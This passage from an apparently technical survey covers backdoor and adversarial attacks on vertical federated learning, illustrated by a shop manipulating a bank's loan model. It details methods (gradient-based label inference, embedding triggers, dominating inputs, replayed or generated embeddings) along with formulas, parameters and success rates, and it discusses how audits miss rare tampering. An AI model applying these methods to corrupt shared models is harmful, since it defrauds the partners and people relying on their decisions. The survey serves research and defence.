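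The condition on $\|g_i\|$ selects customers whom the model already classifies with confidence. It also prevents false matches with customers whom the model badly misclassifies, because their $\|g_i\|$ is large and the ratio can be small even when they belong to another class.

Every swap feeds the bank a false embedding, so the shop tries to make few swaps. It trains a small classifier on the results of earlier swaps and tests only the most promising customers in each batch (on CIFAR-10, for example, 14 of 128 samples). It also draws the substitute embedding at random from customers it has already identified, because the bank might notice the same vector arriving under many IDs. The shop makes no swaps in the first few epochs (passes through the data), when gradients are still erratic.

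Once it has found enough good payers, the shop adds a trigger $E$ directly to their embeddings:

$$\hat H = H + E, \qquad E = M \otimes (\beta \cdot \Delta), \qquad \Delta = (+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta, \dots)$$

The mask $M$ contains a 1 for each embedding entry that the trigger changes and a 0 for the rest, and $\otimes$ multiplies entry by entry. The shop picks the entries that vary most across customers and sets $\delta$ to their average standard deviation. With the default $\beta = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the trigger raises two entries by 0.2, lowers the next two by 0.2, and so on. Shifts of this size are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

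The shop strengthens the link between the trigger and the target class in three more ways. During training, it randomly leaves out parts of the trigger and multiplies the rest by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.2, so that the top model doesn't depend on one exact pattern. At prediction time, it sends the full trigger. Before the attack begins, it trains its bottom model with a higher learning rate, which makes the joint model depend more on the shop's embeddings.

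Bai and colleagues tested this with two parties, each holding half the features, and a top model with three trainable layers. The attacker poisoned 1% of its embeddings. For comparison, they combined the same label inference with a simple trigger that overwrites five entries with a fixed pattern.

| Dataset | Share of selected samples truly in the target class | Attack success, fixed pattern | Attack success, VILLAIN trigger | Main-task accuracy, VILLAIN trigger |
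|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 23.7% | 98.7% | 76.9% |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 90.4% | 32.4% | 92.8% | 71.5% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs) | 93.2% | 64.6% | 99.6% | 62.8% |
| Bank Marketing | 94.1% | 59.4% | 97.8% | 90.0% |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 95.2% | 92.3% | 100% | 78.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the attacker chose the right images 96% of the time with either trigger, but the fixed pattern still failed in three out of four cases, so finding the target class is not enough. Part of the gap between the two triggers may reflect their size, since the fixed pattern covered five entries and VILLAIN's trigger works reliably on all datasets only when it covers at least 16 of the 64 entries. Errors in label inference did less damage, as the VILLAIN trigger still succeeded on 79% of CIFAR-10 images with an older inference method that was right only 68%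 of the time.

The attack weakens when the attacker holds a smaller share of the features. On CIFAR-10, success stayed at 98.6% with four parties but fell to 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen. Bai and colleagues did not test gradient replacement. They believed nobody had attacked vertical split learning (their name for splitVFL) this way before, so they compared the attack only with baselines they assembled themselves.

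### Comparing the direction of gradients

Xuan and colleagues, whose retest of gradient replacement gave uneven results, designed their own attack to fix two faults they saw in that method. In their view, it depends on the choice of known sample and neglects the other parties' features, which can outweigh whatever the attacker's bottom model has learned.

Their attacker also starts with one labelled target-class sample. In each batch, it picks five other samples and sends the known sample's embedding under their IDs, much as in VILLAIN. It then compares the direction of each returned gradient $g_j$ with the direction of the known sample's own gradient $g_t$, using cosine similarity:

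$$\cos(g_t, g_j) = \frac{g_t \cdot g_j}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_j\|}$$

The similarity is 1 if the two gradients point the same way and $-1$ if they point in opposite directions. The attacker treats a sample as belonging to the target class when the similarity exceeds 0.6.

Suppose, again in aggVFL, that the employee's gradient is $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. If the shop uses the employee's embedding for a second good payer, the gradient might be $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$. The two gradients differ only because the bank has different records on the two customers, and their similarity is above 0.99. If the shop uses the same embedding for a late payer, the gradient might be $(0.5, -0.6, 0.1)$, whose similarity to the employee's is about $-0.9$.

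Bai and colleagues ignore a gradient's direction, arguing that only its length reflects the loss. Both methods found the right samples in most cases, so length and direction evidently both carry information about the label. The directional test made its mistakes between similar classes, such as taking some dogs for cats. The main experiments used a top model with a single linear layer followed by softmax, for which the argument about directions holds best. Adding one to three hidden layers made the directional attack less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but had no clear effect on the breast tissue images and film reviews.

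Xuan and colleagues make the top model rely on the trigger by removing features it could use instead. When the bank asks for a good payer's embedding, the shop takes the purchase history of a random customer from the same batch, adds the gift card and feeds the result to its bottom model. After many substitutions, the poisoned customers have only the gift card and the label in common on the shop's side. The top model can still learn from the bank's own records on them, which remain genuine.

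The triggers were small white squares in the centre of the images and an inserted marker word in the film reviews. The attacker poisoned 1% of the training samples.

| Dataset | Attack success, original features kept | Attack success, features replaced | Main-task accuracy, features replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46% | 95% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 44% | 93% | 79% |
| BHI (breast tissue images) | 88% | 99% | 90% |
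| IMDB (film reviews) | 63% | 99% | 85% |

Replacing the features doubled the success rate on both sets of photographs. Without the replacement, the success rate on the film reviews was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Main-task accuracy fell by less than one point on three datasets and by 2.4 points on the tissue images. Poisoning more samples did not help. On ImageNet, the success rate fell once the attacker poisoned more than 3% of the samples, probably because the top model learned to give less weight to features from a party that sent so many misleading ones.

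### Labelling everything with outside data

*BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) assumes a better-informed attacker. (Xuan and colleagues use the same name for a largely different attack.) This attacker has a small set of labelled samples from outside the training data: 40 for CIFAR-10, 400 for CIFAR-100, 40 for CINIC-10 and 100 for Criteo, a dataset of clicks on advertisements. It runs these samples through its bottom model, trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings and uses the classifier to label all the training samples.

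Such a set is easy to collect for images, because anyone can look at a picture and see a dog. It would be harder for the shop, because a purchase history doesn't show whether the customer repaid a loan. The shop would have to learn that from the customers themselves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* that label inference requires a lot of extra information that attackers can't readily get in practice.

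The backdoor in this attack works between two chosen classes. The attacker picks a source class, say "defaulted", and a target class, say "repaid on time", and tries to make the bottom model produce almost the same embedding for a defaulter with the trigger as for an ordinary good payer. If $x^s_i$ is a source-class sample, $x^t_i$ a target-class sample and $\delta$ now stands for the trigger, the attacker minimises

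$$\sum_i \left\| G_k(x^s_i + \delta) - G_k(x^t_i) \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$$

In the formula, the attacker adjusts the bottom model $G_k$. In the accompanying description, the attacker also alters some target-class samples to move them towards the triggered source-class samples. Both changes are meant to give the top model nearly identical vectors for the two groups. Since the bank labels the altered target-class samples "repaid on time", the top model should predict the same for triggered defaulters.

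The attacker computes a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of an image influences the classifier's loss, and places the trigger, a small patch, in the most sensitive area. On CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate from 62% with random placement to 85%. The attacker can also choose two classes whose embeddings lie close together, such as dogs and cats. At a smaller poisoning budget, this choice raised the success rate from 72% to 84%.

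Naseri and colleagues count their budget as a share of the target class, so their 10% on CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which other papers report as 1%. Their 1% is 50 images. The next table gives results for two parties and randomly chosen classes.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy, 10% of target class poisoned | Attack success, 10% poisoned | Attack success, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
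| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 77% | 85% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74% | 70% | 78% | 47% |
| CINIC-10 | 73% | 69% | 74% | 55% |
| Criteo | 71% | 67% | 79% | 58% |

The attack lowers accuracy by about four points on every dataset because it is designed to make two classes harder to tell apart. The Criteo figures need some caution. The dataset has only two classes, and the model misclassified 29% of samples before any attack, so a fair number of triggered samples would probably have been classified as the target class even without the attack.

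The attacker spends the early rounds of training on label inference and the later ones on poisoning, and the attack's success depends heavily on when the attacker switches. On CIFAR-10, with 100 rounds in total, switching after round 60 gave 85% success. Switching after round 10 gave 35%, because the inferred labels were still poor, and switching after round 90 gave 37%, because too little time remained to plant the trigger. Naseri and colleagues switched when main-task accuracy reached about 70% of its final value. A passive party can't see that accuracy or its final value, so a real attacker would have to guess when to switch.

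Zhao and colleagues found the same sensitivity in other forms of label inference. In their experiments, gradients grouped samples by class only early in training, while embeddings were useless until the bottom model had learned to extract relevant features. The timing of both changes depends on the difficulty of the task, which the attacker doesn't control.

The attacker needs labelled examples of the source and target classes and can treat everything else as unknown. Naseri and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with labels for only seven of the ten classes, and then for four, and the success rate stayed at 85% and 84%. Zhao and colleagues also list this attack among those that require knowledge of every class, which overstates the requirement.

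### Grouping samples without any labels

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, remove the need for labelled samples. They show that the gradients of a party's embeddings reflect the labels closely enough for the attacker to collect a set of samples from one class.

The gradient formula for a linear top model, $g = \sum_j S_j w_j - w_y$ (where $S_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, $w_j$ the weights for that class, and $y$ the true class), shows why gradients can reveal a customer's class. At the start of training, the model gives every class roughly the same probability, so the sum is about the same for every customer. The gradients then differ mainly in $w_y$, so they form one cluster per class. As the model improves, the gradients shrink, and the remaining differences depend more on how hard each customer is to classify.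 This would also explain why Zhao and colleagues found gradients informative only in early training.

Shen and colleagues also address the competition between the trigger and ordinary features. They found that models tend to ignore triggers, or learn them only weakly, because the ordinary features already predict the label. To counter this, they switch selected poison samples, which disrupts the learning of those features while preserving accuracy on clean data. Xuan and colleagues had used their random replacements as a similar remedy two years earlier.

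Whether the attack needs labels depends on the attacker's goal. Shen and colleagues say that it requires no additional label information, but Zhao and colleagues class it with VILLAIN as an attack that requires knowledge of the target class. The shop can use gradients to infer that a set of customers belong to the same class, but not whether they repaid on time, and a backdoor aimed at the wrong cluster would get applicants rejected. To choose the right cluster, the shop needs at least one customer whose outcome it knows, or some other clue, such as the size of each group.

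To get around this, Zhao and colleagues propose that the attacker plant a separate trigger for each cluster, wait until the system is in use, then send queries with each trigger and observe the results. The shop might notice, for instance, that applicants with one trigger tend to get loans. No published attack does this yet. VILLAIN, the attack by Xuan and colleagues, and the label-free attack all use the same trigger whatever the target class. Zhao and colleagues also found that several triggers in one model can interfere with each other, sometimes drastically.

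### Colluding parties that don't need gradients

All the attacks so far use either the active party's gradients or a bottom model trained with them. The active party can interfere with these attacks, for example by adding noise to the gradients it returns. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning*, Lee, Fang and colleagues (2025) infer labels before training starts, when the active party has no influence on the inference.

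They consider a different kind of system, in which many small devices, such as sensors or military drones, each hold a fragment of the data. An enemy has taken over several of these devices. A single device may see only sky in a picture of a truck, so the captured devices exchange fragments with their neighbours in a private network. The captured devices also share 350 to 560 labelled samples, depending on the dataset.

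Each attacker then trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sample into a short code and reconstructs the sample from it. The training includes a triplet loss, which compares an anchor sample $a$ from the target class with another target-class sample $p$ and a sample $n$ from a different class:

$$\max\left(d^2(a,p) - d^2(a,n) + \kappa,\; 0\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two codes and $\kappa$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the squared distance to $n$ exceeds the squared distance to $p$ by at least $\kappa$, so training pulls the codes of the target class together and pushes others away. A classifier trained on the codes then identifies further members of the target class, and only those classified with very high confidence are accepted. Finally, the attackers vote and poison only samples that more than half of them identified.

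During training, the attackers replace their fragments of these samples with autoencoder-generated fragments that resemble the target class without copying any real sample. They then add the trigger, either splitting one large trigger among themselves or giving each attacker a smaller one. They intensify the trigger by multiplying its background by 20 to 95, depending on the dataset.

In the main experiments, five of ten clients were attackers and poisoned between 0.5% and 1% of the samples. The attack succeeded on 94.9% of triggered samples on MNIST, 88.2% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 94.0% on CIFAR-10. Main-task accuracy was 98.0%, 88.5% and 58.2% respectively, close to accuracy without an attack. The team also tested SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and a 20-class version of CIFAR-100, and again reported higher success than for VILLAIN or the attack by Xuan and colleagues.

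Two parts of the method were essential. When the attackers kept the original fragments, success on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.7% to 12.1%. This is the strongest evidence so far that a clean-label trigger is not enough on its own to outweigh the ordinary features. Voting also mattered when each attacker had its own small trigger. Without a vote, the attackers often poisoned different samples, so the top model rarely received the complete set of triggers, and success on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.8% to 34.5%.

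The cooperative attack does not depend on gradients, so it still worked when the server added a small amount of noise to them as a defence. It succeeded on 89.5% of CIFAR-10 samples, while VILLAIN's success rate fell from 67.1% to 2.3%. The noise also lowered the system's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten points.

Lee and colleagues found that attack success generally rose as they added links between the attackers. With very few links, the attackers on MNIST and SVHN agreed on no samples and so poisoned nothing. The paper also proves a bound on how far the attack can disturb training. Suppose there are $K$ parties including the server, and the attack changes each party's gradient by at most $\delta$ in expected squared length. With suitably decreasing step sizes, the smallest expected squared gradient that training reaches is at most $2K\delta$ plus terms that shrink to zero. If $\delta =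 0$, training therefore approaches a point where the loss is flat. The bound doesn't predict how often the trigger will work.

This attack is less of a concern for the bank and the shop than for a network of sensors. It requires several passive parties willing to show each other their raw data, which companies usually join vertical federated learning to avoid.

### Triggers in the input and in the embedding

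VILLAIN adds its trigger to the embedding, while the other four attacks change the input. An input trigger has to pass through the bottom model, and if that model hardly responds to it, the top model receives almost nothing to learn from. An embedding trigger reaches the top model directly, and the attacker can set its exact size.

Zhao and colleagues found that embedding triggers can be more effective than input triggers. Bai and colleagues found in their one direct comparison that the difference can be small. They repeated VILLAIN with input triggers of various sizes (presumably in pixels for images and in columns for the financial data). At size 3, the success rate exceeded 98% on five of the six datasets. On CINIC-10, it rose from 46.6% at size 2 to 98.6% at size 3. ImageNette needed a much larger trigger, with a success rate of 41.7% at size 14 and 98.7% at size 42. An input trigger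 can therefore match an embedding trigger if it is large enough for the bottom model to detect.

Embedding triggers also avoid the limits on raw inputs, but this advantage is limited because the attacker runs the bottom model on its own machines and can feed it any numbers. The server receives only the resulting embeddings. If the images used by Lee and colleagues are on the common scale from 0 to 1, their intensified triggers have values far beyond what a camera could record. Input limits matter when somebody else checks the data or when the trigger has to occur naturally.

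A naturally occurring trigger can activate the backdoor without further tampering. If the trigger is a gift card, any customer who buys one activates the backdoor, and the shop can process the query honestly. The backdoor would still work after the person who planted it had left the company. With an embedding trigger, the shop controls precisely who benefits, but somebody there has to alter the message each time the bank asks about a favoured applicant.

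*Silent Poisoning*, a study from the Beijing Institute of Technology, develops an attack of each type. Its input attack uses the gradients from training to make subtle changes to local data, without a substitute for the top model. Its embedding attack moves the attacker's embeddings towards those of the target class. Both attacks include a penalty for statistical irregularities that might reveal the attacker. An attacker that can send any embedding at prediction time may not need to plant a trigger, and *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) presents an attack without one.

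### What each attacker has to know

The success rates above come from setups with different models, data splits and numbers of parties, and they don't carry over well from one setup to another. Bai and colleagues reported 98.7% for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10, and Xuan and colleagues reported 95.0% for their attack. When Lee and colleagues ran both on the same dataset, with ten clients and five attackers, they got 67.1% for VILLAIN and 36.5% for Xuan and colleagues' attack. Lee and colleagues had to adapt both methods to several attackers and were comparing them with their own attack, so these lower figures are no more definitive than the original ones.

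The second of those results had a standard deviation of 36 points across runs. Lee and colleagues attribute this variation to the choice of known sample, which sometimes made the attack fail completely. Xuan and colleagues had already criticized gradient replacement for depending on that choice and described their own method as insensitive to it.

The required knowledge is easier to compare, and the next table sets it out for the five attacks.

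| Attack | Labels the attacker needs in advance | How it finds target-class samples | Place of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN (Bai and colleagues) | One target-class sample | Length of gradients after swapping embeddings | Embedding |
| BadVFL (Xuan and colleagues) | One target-class sample | Direction of gradients after swapping embeddings | Input |
| BadVFL (Naseri and colleagues) | 40 to 400 samples, including the source and target classes | Classifier trained on the bottom model's embeddings | Input |
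| Label-free attack (Shen and colleagues) | None to form a group, but some clue to aim at a particular class | Similarity of embedding gradients | Input |
| Cooperative attack (Lee and colleagues) | 350 to 560 samples, shared among several attackers | Autoencoder trained on pooled features, then a vote | Input, split among the attackers |

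## Targeted attacks made when the model is used

The shop can follow the protocol throughout training and cheat only when loan applications come in. The bank needs an embedding from the shop for every application, and under the basic protocol it cannot check that the shop computed that embedding from the applicant's real records.

In aggVFL, the shop can add enough to the score for "repaid on time" to outweigh the bank's records, since the protocol doesn't limit how large the shop's numbers can be. With a trainable top model, the shop first has to find an input or embedding that leads the model to predict "repaid on time". It can search for an input that works with almost anybody's bank records, use the model's predictions to improve an embedding, or copy the embeddings of customers who probably repaid.

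### Inputs that outweigh the other party's data

In *ADI*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) call an input that works with almost anybody's bank records an adversarial dominating input. Let $x_A^*$ be the shop's input, $x_B$ the bank's data on a customer and $f$ the model's score for the target class. The input is dominating if

$$\text{Var}_{x_B}\big(f(x_A^*, x_B)\big) \leq \epsilon$$

for some small $\epsilon$. In other words, the score hardly changes when the shop's input meets a different customer's bank records. An ordinary adversarial example, which is an input altered to make a model misclassify one particular record, usually stops working in that situation. For their experiments, Pang and colleagues count an input as dominating if at least 95% of the bank's test records lead to the target class when combined with it. They also report results for a stricter threshold of 99%.

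Researchers have proved that, in vertical logistic regression and in neural networks split between parties, inputs exist that let one party largely determine the model's output, whatever the other party contributes. For example, suppose a shop and a bank share a logistic regression model. The model adds a term from the shop to a term from the bank and turns the sum $z$ into a score with the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the bank's term always lies between $-4$ and 4 and the shop raises its own term to 10, the sum lies between 6 and 14, and the score never falls below 0.997. A further proof covers an attacker that keeps every feature within its normal range of variation.

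To find a dominating input, the shop persuades a few people to apply to the bank and tell the shop what data they submitted. In the MNIST experiment, 20 records were enough. The shop observes the model's predictions for these people and adjusts its own input to raise the target class's score and reduce the influence of the bank's features. It estimates gradients from small differences between predictions, so it doesn't need the bank's model or training data.

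The next table shows how many of the attacker's inputs were dominating at the 95% threshold before and after the attack. The attacker kept the changes within each feature's normal variation. In the last column, the attacker knew only the range of the other party's features and made up the 20 records.

| Dataset | Unaltered inputs | Attack with real records | Attack with made-up records |
|---|---|---|---|
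| NUS-WIDE | 0.0% | 40.0% | 14.9% |
| Credit (credit card defaults) | 25.0% | 54.1% | 54.0% |
| Vehicle (vehicle outlines) | 0.9% | 87.1% | 57.2% |
| MNIST | 0.9% | 33.9% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.6% | 91.3% | 69.3% |

The Credit dataset is closest to the bank's problem, but its result is the least convincing. It has only two classes, a quarter of the ordinary inputs already dominated the prediction, and random inputs did so in 52.7% of cases, so the attack added almost nothing. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE, random inputs never reached the threshold, so noise alone clearly doesn't explain the attack's effect. The stricter threshold cut the MNIST figure from 33.9% to 4.9%.

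Pang and colleagues also attacked a system in which one party holds pictures and the other asks questions about them. They managed to alter 10.9% of the pictures so that each one controlled the answer to every question asked about it.

The shop may also have a financial motive. Pang and colleagues note that participants are often paid for each prediction according to how much their data contributed to it. A dominating input makes the bank's features appear to contribute almost nothing, so this payment formula would reward the shop for the attack.

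*Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* argues that most attacks with adversarial inputs are impractical in real applications because they require queries to the server's model, parts of complete test samples or labelled data. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Graph-based Vertical Federated Learning*, by Liu, Jiang and colleagues, studies the same threat in systems whose parties also hold links between records, such as payments between customers.

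### Replaying an embedding or building a better one

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) manipulate the embedding directly in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party*. Their method, HijackVFL for short, has two main forms.

In the replay attack, the shop looks for customers whom the model classifies as good payers with high confidence and stores their embeddings. When the bank asks about an applicant the shop wants to help, the shop sends one of the stored embeddings.

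The generation attack tries to build an embedding that favours the target class more strongly than any real customer's. The shop starts with a vector $v$ of zeros, raises and lowers one entry at a time by a small amount $h$, and observes the effect on the predicted probabilities $p_j$:

$$g_i \approx \frac{\ell(v + h e_i) - \ell(v - h e_i)}{2h}, \qquad \ell(v) = \max_{j \neq \tau} p_j - p_\tau$$

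Here $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\tau$ is the target class. The loss $\ell$ is negative when the target class scores higher than all others. The shop changes each entry in the direction that lowers the loss. Qiu and colleagues allowed 300 such steps, which take 600 queries.

A bank won't normally process 600 applications from the same person, so the shop prepares the embedding in advance, using other customers whom the model assigns to a given source class. An embedding built on predicted defaulters should work for a new applicant whom the model would also classify as a defaulter.

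Both forms of the attack require the shop to see the probabilities. Qiu and colleagues consider this realistic because a participant may need them to advise a client or to calculate its payment. If the bank doesn't share the probabilities, the shop can train a substitute for the top model using the true labels of about 1% of the samples. This version was less effective but still worked when the attacker held more than half of the features, or more than 30% in tasks with two classes.

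Qiu and colleagues also tested an attack in which the attacker prepares the model during training. The attacker adds one fixed random vector to the embeddings of some samples it knows to be in the target class. This makes the top model more sensitive to that vector, and the generation attack then starts its search from the vector instead of from zeros.

On CIFAR-10, the attacker held half of each image and knew the labels of 50 target-class images, which is 1% of the class. Poisoning those images raised the generation attack's success rate from nearly 60% to over 90%, and the replay attack's from 30% to 47%. The attacker could still see the output probabilities, so these figures measure what a few labels add to that access, not what an attacker could achieve with the labels alone.

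Poisoning was usually weak without either attack. When the attacker held 30% of each CIFAR-10 image, adding the random vector at prediction time almost never produced the target class. Poisoning 9% of the class instead of 1% raised the success rate to just over 10%. The exceptions were Criteo and IMDB, two-class datasets on which the vector alone achieved a high success rate once the attacker held more than half of the features.

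The choice of classes strongly affects these results. The main CIFAR-10 experiments tried to make the model classify airplanes as automobiles. With 30% of the features, the generation attack succeeded for 57% of samples with this pair, but averaged only 21% over all 90 possible pairs. It made the model classify 87% of horses as deer, but fewer than 1% of automobiles as deer. If lending behaves the same way, the shop would probably find it easier to get a late payer classified as a good payer than someone with a long history of default.

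The value of the attacker's data also affects how often an attack succeeds. On a dataset of Android apps, the replay attack succeeded every time when the attacker held the app permissions, but only 22% of the time with the written descriptions. The generation attack always succeeded with either kind of data.

For comparison, Qiu and colleagues tested a much simpler attack, in which the attacker multiplies the embedding of a random target-class sample by a number such as 10. On datasets with more than two classes, this worked better than replaying an embedding at its original size.

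### An averaged embedding in place of a trigger

The attack in *Is the Trigger Essential?*, from February 2026, combines copying with this kind of scaling. The attacker needs one labelled example of every class but doesn't need to see any predictions. It proceeds as follows:

1. It trains its bottom model honestly and records the embeddings from the last pass through the data.
2. It groups these embeddings around those of its labelled examples and gives each group the label of its example.
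3. It finds the centre $\bar{e}_\tau$ of the target class's group and builds substitute embeddings $\tilde{e} = \eta\,\bar{e}_\tau + \delta$, where $\eta$ is a scaling factor and $\delta$ is a little random noise.
4. When the active party asks about a chosen sample, it sends one of these substitutes.

The scaling compensates for the honest parties' embeddings. With three honest passive parties and one attacker, a scaling factor slightly above 3 worked well. Success usually fell sharply when the factor was more than twice the number of honest parties per attacker, perhaps because very large embeddings push the model towards other wrong classes.

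The experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and Criteo. The active party held only labels, and four passive parties (three for Criteo) held the features. The table compares the attack's success rate with those of VILLAIN, BASL and the version of BadVFL by Naseri and colleagues. BASL derives an embedding trigger from the centre of a group of similar embeddings.

| Dataset | Triggerless attack | VILLAIN | BadVFL | BASL |
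|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.0% | 1.9% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.1% | 11.6% | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.1% | 7.9% | 9.2% | 9.1% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Criteo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

Every attack nearly always worked on Criteo. With a single passive party, VILLAIN and BadVFL both had success rates of about 95% or more on all five datasets. The triggerless attack reached 100% in that test, but this was almost inevitable because the attacker supplied the model's entire input. The paper describes the new attack as 2 to 50 times as successful as the others, which isn't true in either case.

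The results for VILLAIN with four parties are hard to reconcile with those of Bai and colleagues, who reported 98.6% on CIFAR-10 with the same number of parties. Label inference probably explains much of the difference. In the 2026 comparison, every method inferred CIFAR-10 labels with only about 21% accuracy, while Bai and colleagues found target-class samples with 96% accuracy. If an attacker plants a trigger in the wrong samples, the top model learns the wrong association, whereas sending a substitute embedding requires only a rough idea of what the target class looks like. The comparison therefore shows that the triggerless attack tolerates poor label inference much better, but not that triggers generally fail with four parties.

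The attack also weakens as the number of parties grows. On CINIC-10, it succeeded for 92% of attacked samples with four passive parties (in a separate run), 78% with eight and 54% with 32. With 32 parties, it succeeded for 65% of the samples that truly belonged to the class the attacker meant to change. The paper calls this high performance, and it is far above the 10% expected from guessing, but the attacker would still fail in a large share of cases.

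Qiu and colleagues found the opposite, that attacks succeeded more often as more parties joined. They kept the attacker's share at 10% of the features and divided the rest among more participants, so the largest honest party became weaker. In the triggerless experiments, the attacker's share shrank as well. The balance between the attacker and the honest parties therefore seems to matter more than the number of parties.

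A more basic doubt concerns the groups of embeddings that the triggerless attack relies on. In a March 2026 paper on label inference, Liu and colleagues, an overlapping team, call it misleading to assume that a well-trained bottom model represents the labels well. They measured the mutual information between the labels and each layer's output, which is how much one reveals about the other. The highest value in the top model was 13 to 307 times the highest value in the bottom model. The bottom model's embeddings also revealed less about the labels as more parties joined.

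Pictures of the same digit look alike, so they form groups that match the labels. Purchase histories might instead group customers by age or income. The centre of one good payer's group could then represent young parents, for example, rather than good payers, so sending it to the bank might not help an applicant.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VTarbel*, show that targeted attacks at prediction time can also succeed against systems that screen embeddings for anomalies.

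### How attacks in training and in use differ

An attack made only at prediction time does not change the joint model's honestly trained weights, so the bank will find nothing wrong however thoroughly it tests the finished model. HijackVFL with poisoning combines both kinds of attack, since the attacker changes the weights during training and later sends a false embedding.

Attacks at prediction time may require as much knowledge as attacks during training, or more. VILLAIN needs one labelled sample of the target class, whereas the triggerless attack needs one from every class. The search for dominating inputs requires predictions for a few cooperating customers, or at least the range of the bank's features and a way to test made-up records. HijackVFL requires either output probabilities or some labels. Some of these attacks are harder if the bank doesn't share its predictions, but this doesn't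 stop the triggerless attack.

An attack at prediction time stops as soon as the shop behaves honestly again. The bank may still be left with loans it has already approved, but the next applicant's prediction is not manipulated. A backdoor that responds to the gift card can continue to cause harm, whereas one with an embedding trigger normally does nothing until somebody adds the trigger to a message.

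The two kinds of attack also leave different evidence. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training-time attackers have to interfere for a long time, which causes noticeable statistical changes in embeddings and gradients. The altered weights also remain after training, although the bank can inspect only its own part of the model. An attack at prediction time may leave only one unusual embedding, which is lost if the bank doesn't store the messages it receives.

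A wrong prediction is weak evidence of cheating because honest models make mistakes too. The bank may learn only years later that an approved borrower has defaulted. Qiu and colleagues add that with two parties it is hard to tell from a wrong prediction whether a participant cheated. The shop's data may have pointed to repayment and the bank's to default, and the bank can't tell from the outcome whether the shop's embedding was false or just uninformative.

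The bank can try to stop a training-time attack by examining embeddings during training, inspecting its top model before using it, and screening messages afterwards. If the attacker behaves honestly until the model is in use, the bank can record in advance what normal embeddings look like, but it cannot detect the attack until a false embedding arrives. Some decisions leave little time for detection. Huang and colleagues give the example of a card issuer that uses a payment company's data and must approve or decline a payment almost immediately.

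They therefore propose checking a random sample of predictions during normal operation. Protected hardware at the data provider and an outside coordinator together repeat the provider's calculation, using the stored data and the tested model. The party that requested the prediction then compares the results. If the provider tampers with more than 5.4% of predictions, the audit has a 99.99% chance of detecting it.

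If the shop alters a share $K$ of predictions and the bank checks $m$ of them at random, the probability that the bank misses the tampering is about $(1-K)^m$. With $K = 0.054$, the bank needs about 166 checks to reduce this to 0.01%. But a shop that wants to help only a few friends might alter one prediction in a thousand. With the same 166 checks, the bank would then catch it only about 15% of the time.

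This audit would also miss a backdoor with a naturally occurring trigger. When a customer with the gift card applies, the shop runs the tested model on the customer's real records, so the repeated calculation gives the same embedding. A bank worried about both kinds of attack would have to check the training process as well as the predictions.

### Whether an attack that plants nothing is a backdoor

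*Is the Trigger Essential?* uses "backdoor" for any attack that lets a participant change the predictions for samples it chooses, and calls its own method a "triggerless backdoor attack". It also calls dominating inputs an "untargeted backdoor" attack, although Pang and colleagues let the attacker choose the target class.

There is a reasonable case for this broad usage. The active party sees much the same behavior with or without a trigger, since the model works normally until the attacker decides to change a prediction. The shop's software is also part of the deployed system, so if it contains an instruction to send a false embedding for certain applicants, the system has a hidden rule, even though nobody trained it into the model.

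But the same paper defines a backdoor attack as one that implants triggers into the model, which its own attack doesn't do. Other researchers use "backdoor" more narrowly. Tan and colleagues distinguish "training-phase backdoor attacks" from "inference-phase adversarial attacks". Qiu and colleagues list HijackVFL separately from backdoors, and Pang and colleagues present dominating inputs as a generalisation of adversarial examples.

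The narrow usage of "backdoor" is more helpful to a defender because it indicates whether the trained model contains something to find and remove. For example, pruning suspicious neurons from the top model makes sense only if an attacker has changed that model. By this standard, the triggerless attack, dominating inputs and HijackVFL without poisoning are not backdoors. HijackVFL with poisoning is a borderline case. On Criteo and IMDB, the vector that the attacker added during training could change predictions without further search, which makes it a trigger in the ordinary sense. On CIFAR-10, the added vector had almost no effect until the attacker used it as the starting point for a stronger embedding.

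## Noisy samples and missing features

Every attack described so far pushes the model towards a class the attacker chose. A shop that only wants the bank's model to perform badly, perhaps because it has started lending money itself, has an easier job. It can add random numbers to its data before computing an embedding, or it can send nothing. Zou and colleagues include both attacks in the VFLAIR benchmark and list no requirements for either. The shop can carry them out without knowing any labels or seeing any predictions.

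### How VFLAIR runs the two attacks

In the noisy-sample attack, the passive party adds noise from the normal distribution $N(0, 2)$ to a random 1% of the test samples. In the missing-feature attack, it replaces a quarter of its embeddings with zeros before sending them. In both cases, the active party combines the embeddings as usual.

| | Noisy-sample attack | Missing-feature attack |
|---|---|---|
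| What the attacker changes | Its features, before they enter the bottom model | Its embedding, after the bottom model |
| Size of the change | Random noise from $N(0, 2)$ | Every entry becomes 0 |
| Share of test samples | 1% | 25% |
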